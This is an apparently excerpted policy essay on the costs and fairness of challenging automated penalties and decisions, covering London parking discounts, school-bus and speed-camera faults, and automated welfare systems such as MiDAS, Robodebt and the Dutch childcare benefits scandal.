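London authorities halve a penalty if the driver pays within 14 days, as GB News' *Drivers left outraged as traffic fines in London peak to record high* reports. Let *F* be the full penalty, *D* the discounted one, *c* the cost of contesting in time and trouble, and *s* the chance of winning. Paying at once costs *D*. Contesting costs *c*, plus the full penalty if she loses, which comes to *c* + (1 − *s*) × *F* on average. Contesting is the cheaper choice only if

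*s* > (*F* − *D* + *c*) / *F*

Suppose a £160 penalty is discounted to £80 for a driver who doesn't contest it, and contesting takes £30 of her time. Contesting is cheaper on average only if her chance of winning, *s*, exceeds 110/160, or about 69 per cent. With a two-in-three chance, contesting would cost her £83 on average, including her time, so she would do better to pay the £80 even though she would probably have won.

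Most people pay early. According to Bromley Council's *Annual parking services performance report 2024/25*, the London borough issued 107,453 notices that year, and drivers paid 68,125 of them, or 63 per cent, at the discounted rate. Most of those drivers were presumably in the wrong and benefited from the discount, but the figures can't be used to separate them from people who made the calculation described above.

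An authority can keep the discount available after it refuses a first challenge. A refusal letter from Transport for London, quoted in the forum post *TfL issued me a PCN*, gave the driver another 14 days to pay the lower amount. Where the authority does this, the driver risks only her time by challenging to the authority itself, and the condition becomes *s* > *c*/*D*. If she values the time it takes to write a short letter at £10, she needs better than a one-in-eight chance of success.

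However, the authority may rarely change its mind. Drivers in Croydon made 27,536 formal challenges to moving-traffic penalties in 2024/25, and the council cancelled 482 of the penalties, less than 2 per cent, according to the London Borough of Croydon's *TMA Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026). These figures exclude cases where the council accepted a reduced payment. Croydon was then enforcing road closures that the High Court has since held unlawful, so some of the challenges it rejected were probably against fines that had no legal basis.

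After that refusal, a driver who appeals to the adjudicator loses the discount and faces the 69 per cent threshold. She can therefore keep the low price for as long as she is arguing with the body that fined her, and has to give it up to reach someone independent. Other rules would change the threshold a great deal:

| What happens to the £80 discount | Chance of winning that makes an appeal worthwhile |
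|---|---|
| The driver loses it by appealing | 69% |
| She keeps it until the adjudicator decides | 38% |
| She keeps it, and receives £30 for her time if she wins | 27% |

For a driver who has already missed the discount, a challenge is worthwhile with only a 19 per cent chance of winning, because she owes £160 whether she loses or doesn't challenge. So the present rule discourages a prompt driver with a fairly good case more than a late one with a poor case, which is hard to defend.

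Making appeals easier to write would be of limited help. If a chatbot cut the cost of the driver's time from £30 to £5, the threshold would fall only to 53 per cent, because most of it comes from the lost discount. Chatbot help is also unreliable. London's adjudicators accept AI as a legitimate research tool, but in one appeal, five of the seven cases the driver cited did not exist.

### Putney

A Putney driver was fined £160 after turning off Lower Richmond Road on the morning of 20 December 2025. A white sign marked a zone closed to motor vehicles. The blue sign above it is the national sign for a one-way road where bicycles may go both ways, but the driver told the tribunal that it seemed to show oncoming vehicles. Nobody from Wandsworth Council came to the hearing. The adjudicator, Henry Michael Greenslade, allowed the appeal on 14 September 2026 and cancelled the fine because the signs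 were contradictory, Putney.news reported.

The procedure suited the dispute well. Anyone could photograph the evidence at the roadside, the adjudicator could check both signs against the national rules, and the council had to show that its signs were clear. The decision still came almost nine months after the driver made the turn, and he would have owed the full £160 if he had lost. Few other drivers got as far. In 2026, up to 10 August, the council issued 479 notices at the junction for several kinds of offence. It received a challenge or a letter about 97 of them and cancelled 13.

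### Miami-Dade

In May 2024, the vendor BusPatrol began using cameras on school buses in Miami-Dade County, Florida, to catch drivers who pass a bus while its stop arm is out. Florida law allows drivers to pass if a raised median separates them from the bus. In *‘Stealing from us’*, the Miami Herald and the nonprofit newsroom The Tributary found that the programme had fined some drivers $225 for passing legally in this way, even after sheriff's deputies had reviewed the videos.

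By 19 December the programme had sent 120,000 notices. It collected $19.5 million in its first six months, the equivalent of about 87,000 fines. Each driver had a right to a hearing, but by the end of January 2025 only five challenges had reached the courts, which had scheduled no hearings. One driver, Robert Strongarone, received his notice in September and filled in the appeal form on it. When he finally got through to someone at BusPatrol in January, that person knew nothing about how to get a hearing.

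The sheriff's office blamed the delay on the state's electronic filing portal, which could not take challenges from BusPatrol, according to the Miami Herald. The courts received almost 1,000 challenges two days after reporters asked about the delay.

Five challenges out of 120,000 notices would be a contest rate of one in 24,000, so an official who looked only at the court's figures could have concluded that almost nobody objected. A contest rate is therefore meaningful only if the programme counts challenges when people send them, rather than when a court receives them.

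The Miami Herald reported that in March the sheriff's office put contested violations on hold but had no answer for lawful drivers who had already paid. The sheriff suspended the whole programme on 17 April 2025 after officials found wrong amounts on the tickets (Local 10's *Miami-Dade sheriff suspends school bus citation program over costly errors* (2025)). That spring, a judge dismissed 5,400 contested violations because of faulty paperwork. The Miami Herald's *Audit* revealed in February 2026 that nobody had told the drivers they had won. BusPatrol replied that it had been waiting for confirmed instructions from the public bodies involved.

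The same audit found more than 40,000 uncontested violations that the programme had never taken to court. Florida allows only a year to start a case, so those drivers may end up owing nothing. Drivers who had broken no law but paid as soon as the letter arrived fared worst.

The programme restarted in May 2026. Deputies now check each video against a questionnaire, and state administrative judges hear the challenges, according to Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program*. Using state judges seems a real improvement, because they don't work for the school district, the sheriff or the vendor. BusPatrol still receives $65 from each $225 ticket, on top of a monthly fee for each bus. A company executive says the hearings are mostly virtual and usually take no more than 15 minutes (Pineapple Report's *Broward schools’ bus camera ticket program mired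 by two-year delay*).

### Who gets the tickets

In 2022, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of 3.1 million camera tickets that Chicago sent to its residents from 2015 to 2019. Households in mostly Black ZIP codes received about four tickets each, compared with more than three in mostly Hispanic ZIP codes and fewer than two in mostly white ones. The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among these neighbourhoods.

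ProPublica suggested that the roads explain much of the racial gap in ticketing. The ten park-side speed cameras that issued the most tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit were all on four-lane roads, and six of them were in mostly Black areas. One of the ten, on West 127th Street, issued 22,389 such tickets in 2020. A camera on a two-lane road beside a park in a whiter and richer neighbourhood issued five. Streetsblog Chicago (2022) disputed that road width is to blame for the gap.

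If tickets were wrong equally often everywhere, and nothing above shows otherwise, households in Black neighbourhoods also received about twice as many wrong tickets as households in white areas, and had less money to spare for contesting them. The £30 of time in the London example would also cost some people more than others. A cleaner may lose half a shift to a video hearing that an office worker can join from her desk.

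Late penalties then widen the gap. A $100 ticket in Chicago can grow to $244. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a University of Illinois Chicago study of the city's programme, Sutton and Tilahun found that almost half of the tickets sent to low-income residents incurred extra penalties, compared with 17 per cent for upper-income residents. If every late ticket grew to $244, a $100 ticket would cost a low-income resident about $170 on average and an upper-income resident about $124.

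Rodney Perry, who had left his job to start a business, received 11 camera tickets in Chicago in 2021. Five were for driving 6 or 7 mph over the limit, speeds the city had not ticketed until it lowered its threshold that March. His penalties passed $700, the city clamped his car, and he borrowed from his sister to get it back. Perry accepts responsibility for his tickets, but a driver with debts like his would find it hard to risk a higher bill by contesting a wrong one. ProPublica reports that debts from Chicago tickets, including parking tickets, have sent tens of thousands of people into bankruptcy.

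### The case for keeping it light

There is a good case against adding much procedure. The sums are usually small, and the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* allows a cheaper procedure when less is at stake. The number of notices is also enormous. If drivers appealed one in 20 London notices to the tribunal, it would face about 473,000 appeals a year, eleven times as many as it decides now. The boroughs would have to pay for that by raising penalties, cutting other services or switching off cameras.

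Switching off cameras would probably increase traffic deaths. Sutton and Tilahun estimated that Chicago's speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 per cent. Researchers at Northwestern University found in 2017 that side-impact collisions fell after the city installed red-light cameras. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so the neighbourhoods that receive the most tickets may also benefit most from slower traffic.

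Cameras can also replace police stops, which may be biased and have been fatal for some Black drivers. A wrong camera ticket does much less harm than a stop that ends in a shooting. Sutton and Tilahun caution that the number of tickets, the siting of cameras and the structure of the fines can still reproduce inequality. These are reasons to change the sites and the fines, which a longer hearing would not do. Snow adds that cameras catch far more offenders than officers could, at lower cost, which should strengthen deterrence.

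A light procedure can be better for innocent drivers too. Most would rather have a decision in two weeks from someone who has looked at their photographs than a morning in a courtroom a year later. So the argument is a good one for deciding cases quickly, on paper or by video, and without lawyers. It doesn't justify a form that leads nowhere, as in Miami-Dade, and it does little to justify a discount that drivers lose by appealing.

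Keeping the discount open until the adjudicator decides would be fairly cheap. London's adjudicators refused 23,569 appeals in 2024–25. If every one of those drivers had then paid £80 instead of £160, the authorities would have lost at most £1.9 million, or about 20p for each notice they issued. More people would appeal. If ten times as many drivers lost their appeals, the lost revenue would be about £2 per notice, plus the cost of the adjudicators' time. An authority could therefore test the change for a year. A narrower version would keep the discount only for drivers who first challenged the penalty within 14 days.

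The usual worry about free appeals is that people will file hopeless ones to delay payment. To deter this, London lets adjudicators award costs against a party that behaves frivolously, vexatiously or wholly unreasonably. Authorities won costs in 74 cases that year, and drivers in 46. Awarding costs seems better than requiring a French-style deposit, because it penalizes people who abuse the process, not those who can't afford €135. Freezing late penalties while a challenge is open would also protect people with little money.

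Drivers should be able to file a challenge directly with whoever will decide it, not through a vendor, and get a dated receipt. If nobody offers a hearing within a fixed time, say 90 days, the ticket should lapse. This rule costs nothing to an authority that meets the deadline. Telling drivers the outcome also costs little. At a dollar a letter, notifying the 5,400 Miami-Dade drivers whose challenges succeeded would have cost $5,400, or about 24 fines.

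Some help has to come before anyone disputes a ticket. The Fines and Fees Justice Center recommends replacing fines with warnings and courses where possible, and setting any fines in proportion to what a person can pay. Chicago announced a pilot that halves fines for low-income residents and forgives some of their debt. Smaller fines also reduce the damage from wrong tickets that nobody contests.

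Lastly, an authority should not require drivers to provide evidence they cannot get. London's adjudicators still hear from people who receive penalties, sometimes repeatedly, because a criminal has copied their number plate. Often the driver's only evidence is the reference number of a police report that neither the authority nor the adjudicator can open. The adjudicators have urged the government to issue guidance on what everyone should do in these cases. Letting the tribunal look up the police report would probably settle many of them in minutes.

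## Correcting every case after one challenge succeeds

A driver who wins an appeal gets her own money back. If faulty software caused her penalty, it has probably caused other wrong penalties too, and most of those drivers paid without suspecting an error. System-wide correction means finding and fixing every decision the fault affected, including those nobody challenged. England has been attempting this since a driver disputed a speeding charge on the M5 motorway in 2025.

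### A fault on England's motorways

On some English motorways and major A roads, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic, and cameras have to enforce the limit shown. In 2019 a camera upgrade introduced a timing fault, so the limit a camera enforced could differ from the one on the signs. GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* puts the lag at around ten seconds.

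Ten seconds is also the grace period that the cameras are supposed to allow after each change, according to *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. Suppose the limit drops from 60 mph to 40. A driver who reacts after one second and then slows gently, by one metre per second every second, needs about ten seconds to get down to 40. If the camera receives the new limit five seconds before the sign does, she loses half of her grace period before she can know about the change. When the limit rises from 40 to 60, a camera that lags behind the sign may keep enforcing 40 against drivers who can see a 60.

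Both kinds of error occurred. Motoring Research's *Speeding fines to be cancelled for thousands of drivers* reports that in many of the identified cases, the camera activated too soon after a speed limit change for the driver to react. A camera lag would have given drivers extra time after a limit fell, so lag alone probably doesn't explain the errors.

National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, first heard of a problem in January 2025. That date comes from a review by Tracey Westall, which the transport journalist Chris Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes at length. The transport minister Simon Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a written statement to Parliament, gave the dates that followed:

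- On 10 September 2025, National Highways told the Department for Transport about a fault on the M5, which had come to light through the driver's challenge.
- On 13 October, it told ministers that the fault was national.
- On 17 October, it instructed the camera supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police.
- On 16 December, Lightwood told Parliament, a day after National Highways had told the public.

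The pause came quickly once ministers knew the fault was national. But the Transport Secretary had received a briefing in September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Motorways* (2026), and National Highways had known of an issue for about nine months. It later counted roughly 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, or 1.8 a day. At that rate, there were about 470 between the end of January 2025 and the pause, including 67 after 10 September. In September, it would have been safer to assume that other cameras with the same upgrade had the same fault.

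Ministers then kept the problem from the public for two months. Lightwood explained that they did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement, and possibly change how people drove, before a repair was ready. The worry about safety was reasonable, but the repair still wasn't ready in December, when Lightwood announced that a solution approved by the Home Office, the interior ministry, "has now been agreed". Ten months later the roads minister, Justin Madders, said a solution was still "undergoing thorough testing" (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*).

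In November 2026, Madders revealed that testing had found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, so the police could no longer use them to catch speeding drivers. National Highways ended its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. In total, 154 cameras are now out of use (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). The long delay did let speeding drivers escape prosecution, as Ames complains, but a faster return to service could have put cameras with a second fault back on the road.

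### Ten missed opportunities

Westall identified ten points between the first report and the public announcement at which National Highways or others could have brought the problem under control. Her list of causes, as Ames quotes it, includes "limited use of data and evidence", "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and "voices not heard". The company also failed to follow its own procedures, including those for managing a crisis. She concluded that its senior leaders should have taken responsibility for the problem more quickly and decisively.

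Those wrong assumptions would have been easy to hold because the errors were so spread out. The fault affected 154 cameras in 22 police areas. Each camera averaged about 17 wrong activations over four years, or one every three months, so an alarm like Chicago's, which looks for jumps in a camera's daily count, would not have gone off. If 5 per cent of the affected drivers had complained, each police force would have received about three complaints every two years, and whoever read one could easily have concluded that the driver had missed a sign. The 22 forces together would have received 33 complaints a year, all describing a limit that had just changed.

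National Highways apparently had the evidence to test those complaints. It counted 2,650 errors back to 2021, so it must have had records that distinguished wrong activations from sound ones, presumably the times at which signs changed and cameras fired. Comparing those times once a month would have exposed the fault even if no driver had complained.

Westall, whose review the government called independent, was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport when it appointed her, according to the department's *Independent review on the National Highways NH speeding enforcement issue*. She was therefore independent of National Highways but not of the department, whose ministers had chosen to delay the announcement. Her findings about the company are severe enough to be credible, but a reviewer from outside government would have been better placed to judge the ministers.

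### What "fewer than 0.1%" leaves out

Lightwood pointed out that the affected cameras had activated about 6 million times since 2021, so "fewer than 0.1%" of activations were wrong. The exact share is 0.044 per cent, or about one in 2,260. That is a fair answer to someone who suspects that most motorway speeding fines are bogus, but it is the wrong figure for a driver caught just after the limit changed, because all the errors happened around changes and most of the 6 million activations probably did not.

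Her risk depends on how often the limit changes. Assume that drivers are at risk for ten seconds after each change and that activations are spread evenly through the day:

| Limit changes per camera per day | Activations in the risky seconds, out of 6 million | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 13,900 | 19% |
| 50 | about 34,700 | 8% |
| 100 | about 69,400 | 4% |

These rates are 86 to 430 times the official average, but they are only illustrations. The real rates may be lower, because activations probably cluster just after a limit falls. The government could replace these guesses with data by publishing the number of activations within, say, 30 seconds of a change.

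The errors may also have looked like unusually serious offences. A driver still doing 60 when the camera switches to 40 appears to be 20 mph over the limit, which can lead to a heavier penalty than going slightly over.

An ordinary audit would probably have missed these errors. At this error rate, a random sample of 1,200 activations has a 59 per cent chance of containing none. Under the table's middle assumption, a sample of 100 activations from just after a change would contain about eight errors. Auditors should therefore sample extra cases from the moments when a system switches from one rule to another.

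The figure of 2,650 also counts only the errors that National Highways had found by December 2025. It covers one fault and starts in 2021, although the upgrade began in 2019 and Lightwood had told the company to search back to that year. In January, Sky News' *Thousands more speeding cases could be overturned due to faulty cameras* (2026) reported that the total could rise considerably. These cameras cover 440 miles, or 10 per cent, of the motorways and major A roads that National Highways runs. The government offered a second reassuring percentage by giving their share of all England's roads, which is 0.2 per cent.

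### How other faults came to light

Ireland cancelled more than 2,700 speeding offences because two cameras were faulty. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that the fines were worth hundreds of thousands of euro and that drivers also had penalty points removed. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies, described the case in a September 2026 report. The two Irish cameras produced about as many invalid cases as 154 English ones. Routine checks on each device have a good chance of finding a fault that concentrated, but a fault in shared software can affect cameras across a whole country while producing only a few invalid cases at each one.

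South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines in November 2026 because of a non-compliance issue in mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). The fines came to $4.7 million, or almost $590 each. "Non-compliance" suggests that the cameras didn't meet a legal requirement, but their speed readings may still have been correct. In Colorado Springs, a software update led to more than 2,000 wrong citations, which is another reason to rerun test cases after every update.

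Outsiders have often exposed such faults before the authority acted, as with a driver's challenge on the M5, newspaper reporting in Chicago and a court case in Croydon.

How many people benefit then depends on the method of repayment. Chicago and Croydon waited for drivers to ask, and only a minority got a recheck or a refund. England chose a better method. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, told drivers they didn't need to do anything, because the police would contact everyone affected, repay their fines and remove their points.

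A driver who waits for a letter may never receive one if she has moved house. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the police were contacting each affected driver. Lord Young of Cookham asked whether they had reached everyone and repaid the fines, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). A driver who suspects that the search has missed her also needs some way to check. A web page where people could enter their notice number would help both her and drivers who have moved.

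### Cancelling sound cases along with wrong ones

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the police forces, told all the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed-awareness courses cancelled. Drivers can take these short classes instead of receiving penalty points. Police also dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions.

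Let *p* be the share of wrong cases in a group. Cancelling the whole group gives up

(1 − *p*) / *p*

sound cases for each wrong one. If the cancelled cases had the average error rate, the police gave up about 2,260 sound cases for every wrong one. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, cancelling everything was far too generous. For activations in the ten seconds after a change, on the assumptions in the table, the police would have given up between 4 and 25 sound cases for each wrong one, which is much easier to defend.

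The police had reasons to go further. In October 2025 nobody knew how large the fault was, and every contested prosecution would have become an argument about the cameras. Prosecutors in England generally have six months to start a speeding case, so they could not pause every case until the engineers had finished. The possible second fault makes the decision look wiser than it did at the time.

It still treated similar drivers differently. Someone who took the course in September had already spent an afternoon on it, while someone booked for November no longer had to attend, even if both had been speeding.

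A reasonable rule for future cases would be to cancel only the wrong decisions wherever the records show which ones they are. Where the records don't, the authority should cancel every decision in the smallest group that is certain to contain the errors. This may cancel some sound decisions too, but the authority should accept that loss because it could have kept better records.

### What a refund does not repair

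A British driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years normally loses her licence for at least six months. Suppose she has nine, and a faulty camera adds three. She is banned and loses her job as a delivery driver. A year later the police refund £100 and remove the three points, but by then she has served the ban, someone else has the job, and she has had to tell insurers that she was disqualified. BriefTea noted that some drivers fined under the invalid limit on the A20 faced losses like these.

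Smaller losses are easy to overlook. A driver can normally take a speed-awareness course only once in three years. Someone who took one because of a faulty camera, and was later caught actually speeding, would have received points that she could otherwise have avoided by taking a course. Correcting the first decision therefore means searching for later decisions that relied on it.

Sky News reported that Lord Hendy, a transport minister, suggested drivers might be able to claim compensation if they can prove a financial loss, such as a higher insurance premium. Asking for proof makes sense when someone has lost a job, because the sums are large and vary widely. For insurance, many drivers would have to find several years of old quotations to recover perhaps £150. A standard payment would be simpler. Even if all 2,650 wrong activations had led to penalties, paying £200 for each would cost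 £530,000.

### A procedure for finding the rest

1. Record every challenge by its alleged cause, in one log shared by all the authorities that use the same equipment. The log should include cases that an authority drops. Some of the appeals that London's authorities drop without giving a reason may point to faults that affect other drivers.

2. Investigate when similar complaints reach a number fixed in advance. Suppose that mistaken drivers across the country normally send two complaints a month about a limit that had just changed. If complaints arrive independently, six or more will come in by chance in only about one month out of 60, so six is a sensible trigger. With the 33 genuine complaints a year from the earlier illustration added, there would be a 92 per cent chance of reaching six in at least one of the first six months. A single proven error should be enough by itself if its cause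 could affect other people, as a timing fault obviously could.

3. Pause the affected decisions within a day, and as narrowly as the evidence allows. Once National Highways understood the fault, it might have been able to reject every flag from the minute after a limit change and keep the cameras running. With 50 changes a day, each camera would have lost 50 minutes of enforcement. National Highways had to make its pause through the supplier, so a contract should oblige the supplier to act on such an instruction at once.

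4. Search back to the date of the change that caused the fault, on every device with the same software. This requires the authority to keep the software version and the relevant times with each decision, and an AI agent's decision record needs the equivalent details about its model and instructions. Someone who works for neither the vendor nor the programme should then recheck a random sample of the cases that the search cleared, in case its definition of the fault was too narrow.

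5. Repay people without waiting for them to apply, beginning with anyone who is currently banned from driving or facing a court date. The letter should explain what went wrong and how to claim for other losses. The authority should itself correct the driving record and ask the courts to reopen any later penalty that depended on the wrong one. It should also give each driver a document that she can send to her insurer.

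6. Publish the fault soon after the pause, with its dates, the number of people affected and the number repaid so far. An authority that fears a rise in speeding can withhold the locations of the disabled cameras and send out patrols. It should also set the publication date of any review before the review begins. According to a *Daily Mail* report that Ames quotes, ministers held Westall's findings from July until November.

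## What changes when the decision is about benefits, care or work

A refund repairs most of the harm from a wrong £100 fine. Back pay repairs less of the harm when an agency has stopped someone's only income, and neither payment helps a patient who went without nursing home care while her case was open.

### Where the comparison with cameras weakens

A speed camera measures one physical quantity, and an auditor can check it against two photographs. An official who decides a disability claim has to settle what the person earned, which illnesses she has and whether they stop her working. Suppose a decision depends on ten facts and the agency gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all ten facts will be right in about 90 per cent of files (0.99¹⁰), and about one file in ten will contain an error. Some of those errors won't change the result, but an auditor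 has to check all ten facts to find out. Questions of judgement are even harder to check, since two competent doctors may disagree about whether someone can work.

A working camera should give the same reading each time a car passes at the same speed. A language model can reach different results from the same file because it usually picks its words partly at random, and reordering the documents may also change the answer. If an AI agent wrongly refuses a borderline claim in 30 per cent of runs, a claimant who applies only once has a 30 per cent chance of going without, while one who can apply three times has a 2.7 per cent chance. Rerunning the file is also a poor way to check a refusal, because a second refusal may repeat the same mistake and an approval may be luck.

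A driver ticketed by a camera can often remember the road and who was at the wheel, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software read her application, let alone which line counted against her. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, attributes this opacity to statistics that are too complex for most people to follow and to companies keeping their models and data secret. Showing the model to an expert bound by confidentiality would address the secrecy but not necessarily the complexity.

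### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with records from employers. When it had only a quarterly total, it spread the income evenly over the weeks, according to a summary of the claimants' allegations by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would truthfully report no income for the other eight. Spreading her wages over the quarter would give $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $4,000.

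MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to respond. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, according to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The same court's earlier decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), concerned allegations that no person took part in the findings and that the questionnaires went to claimants' online accounts. Claimants who had found a new job had little reason to open those accounts.

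A claimant had 30 days to protest a finding. If she didn't, it became final, and the state could take her tax refund or part of her wages. If she did, she could appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the courts.

Protesting on time did not always stop the state from collecting. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through the agency's website. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency read what he had submitted and declared its findings void, and it later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

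The best-known error figure, 93 per cent, comes from a first review of 22,427 cases, of which the state found 20,965 not to be fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a later, fuller review of all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70 per cent overall.

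Claimants had resolved another 4,955 cases through appeals, only 7 per cent of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported a "92% error rate" because fraud findings survived in only 8 per cent of appeals, but that figure is an overturn rate rather than an error rate.

Even the 70 per cent figure should be read carefully. The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, the quarterly wages the employer reported turned out not to be for the weeks of the claim. So the accusations of fraud were wrong far more often than the findings of overpayment.

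Camera programmes had already shown the danger of treating silence as an admission and of letting a person's challenge get lost between offices. MiDAS also inferred intent to defraud from a ticked box or a missing form. Speed cameras don't have this problem because speeding, unlike fraud, usually requires no intent.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was making too many. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings broke federal rules.

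The 2017 review led to $20.8 million in refunds. Many people used the money to pay the lawyers who had fought their accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2022 the state's supreme court held that people could also sue for damages, and a $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people are sharing the settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by their lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, so the average payment is below $6,700.

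The settlement announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2024) excluded anyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015 (Dwyer, 2022), probably because claimants had only six months from their first loss to bring a case.

Four claimants sued officials in federal court, but in 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the two supervisors still in the case. It did so because the claimants had received notices before the state took their money, and no earlier case had clearly made such notices unlawful.

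### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department began a similar scheme in 2015. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply better information, the department divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Income averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but it fails for the many recipients who work irregular hours and for students, whose earnings rise and fall with an academic year that doesn't match the tax year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed Robodebt for the royal commission, explained these problems in an article for Austaxpolicy. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key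 source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The department left recipients to prove that the average was wrong. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so in 2016 a person might need payslips from a café job she had left six years earlier. The government could have asked the employer, as it had often done before.

Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Its error rate is hard to define. Some recipients probably had been overpaid, but an averaged income could not show which ones or by how much, and a debt calculated from that average alone had no legal basis.

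People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Its first tier rejected income averaging in many decisions, yet the Robodebt scheme ran until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department did not appeal against them, so no higher ruling settled the matter for everyone else. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

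In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later agreed to refund what people had paid, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the royal commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

Two of these failures resemble ones in traffic enforcement. As on the A20, nobody made sure that the rule was lawful before the computer applied it. A successful challenge also helped only the person who brought it. The evidence, however, was weaker than a camera's reading, which may be wrong but is at least a measurement of the car. Nobody had measured recipients' income in a given fortnight, so the department estimated it by dividing their income over a longer period.

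### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority can reclaim it if their details prove wrong. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

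The model only selected people for scrutiny, and much of the damage came from what officials did next. If a missing receipt meant that a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. They also treated all the clients of suspect childcare agencies as probable fraudsters.

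Parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court. Some received files with most of the text blacked out, so they couldn't tell what they had supposedly done wrong. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent could have notice, a hearing and an independent judge and still lose the whole benefit over a small mistake.

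A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000. That count includes parents whom officials pursued for reasons other than the model's output and leaves out anyone who never came forward, so it doesn't measure the model's error rate.

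Like camera programmes, the Dutch benefits system withheld evidence and used reviewers who didn't know why the machine had chosen a case. But a camera flags a car for something it recorded the car doing, while the Dutch model could flag a parent because she resembled other people. She couldn't disprove that with a photograph. She could also have to repay a year's wages, far more than the fine for driving 2 mph over the limit.

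### Refused care and the appeals that nobody makes

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance that the US government pays for to cover people on Medicare, often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the ones appealed.

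As with camera tickets, that overturn rate doesn't measure the error rate. The reversals come to about 380,000, or 9.3 per cent of all refusals, and the figures don't show how many of the other 3.7 million refusals were sound. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. Some refusals may also have been reasonable on the original file and reversed only after the doctor sent a missing document.

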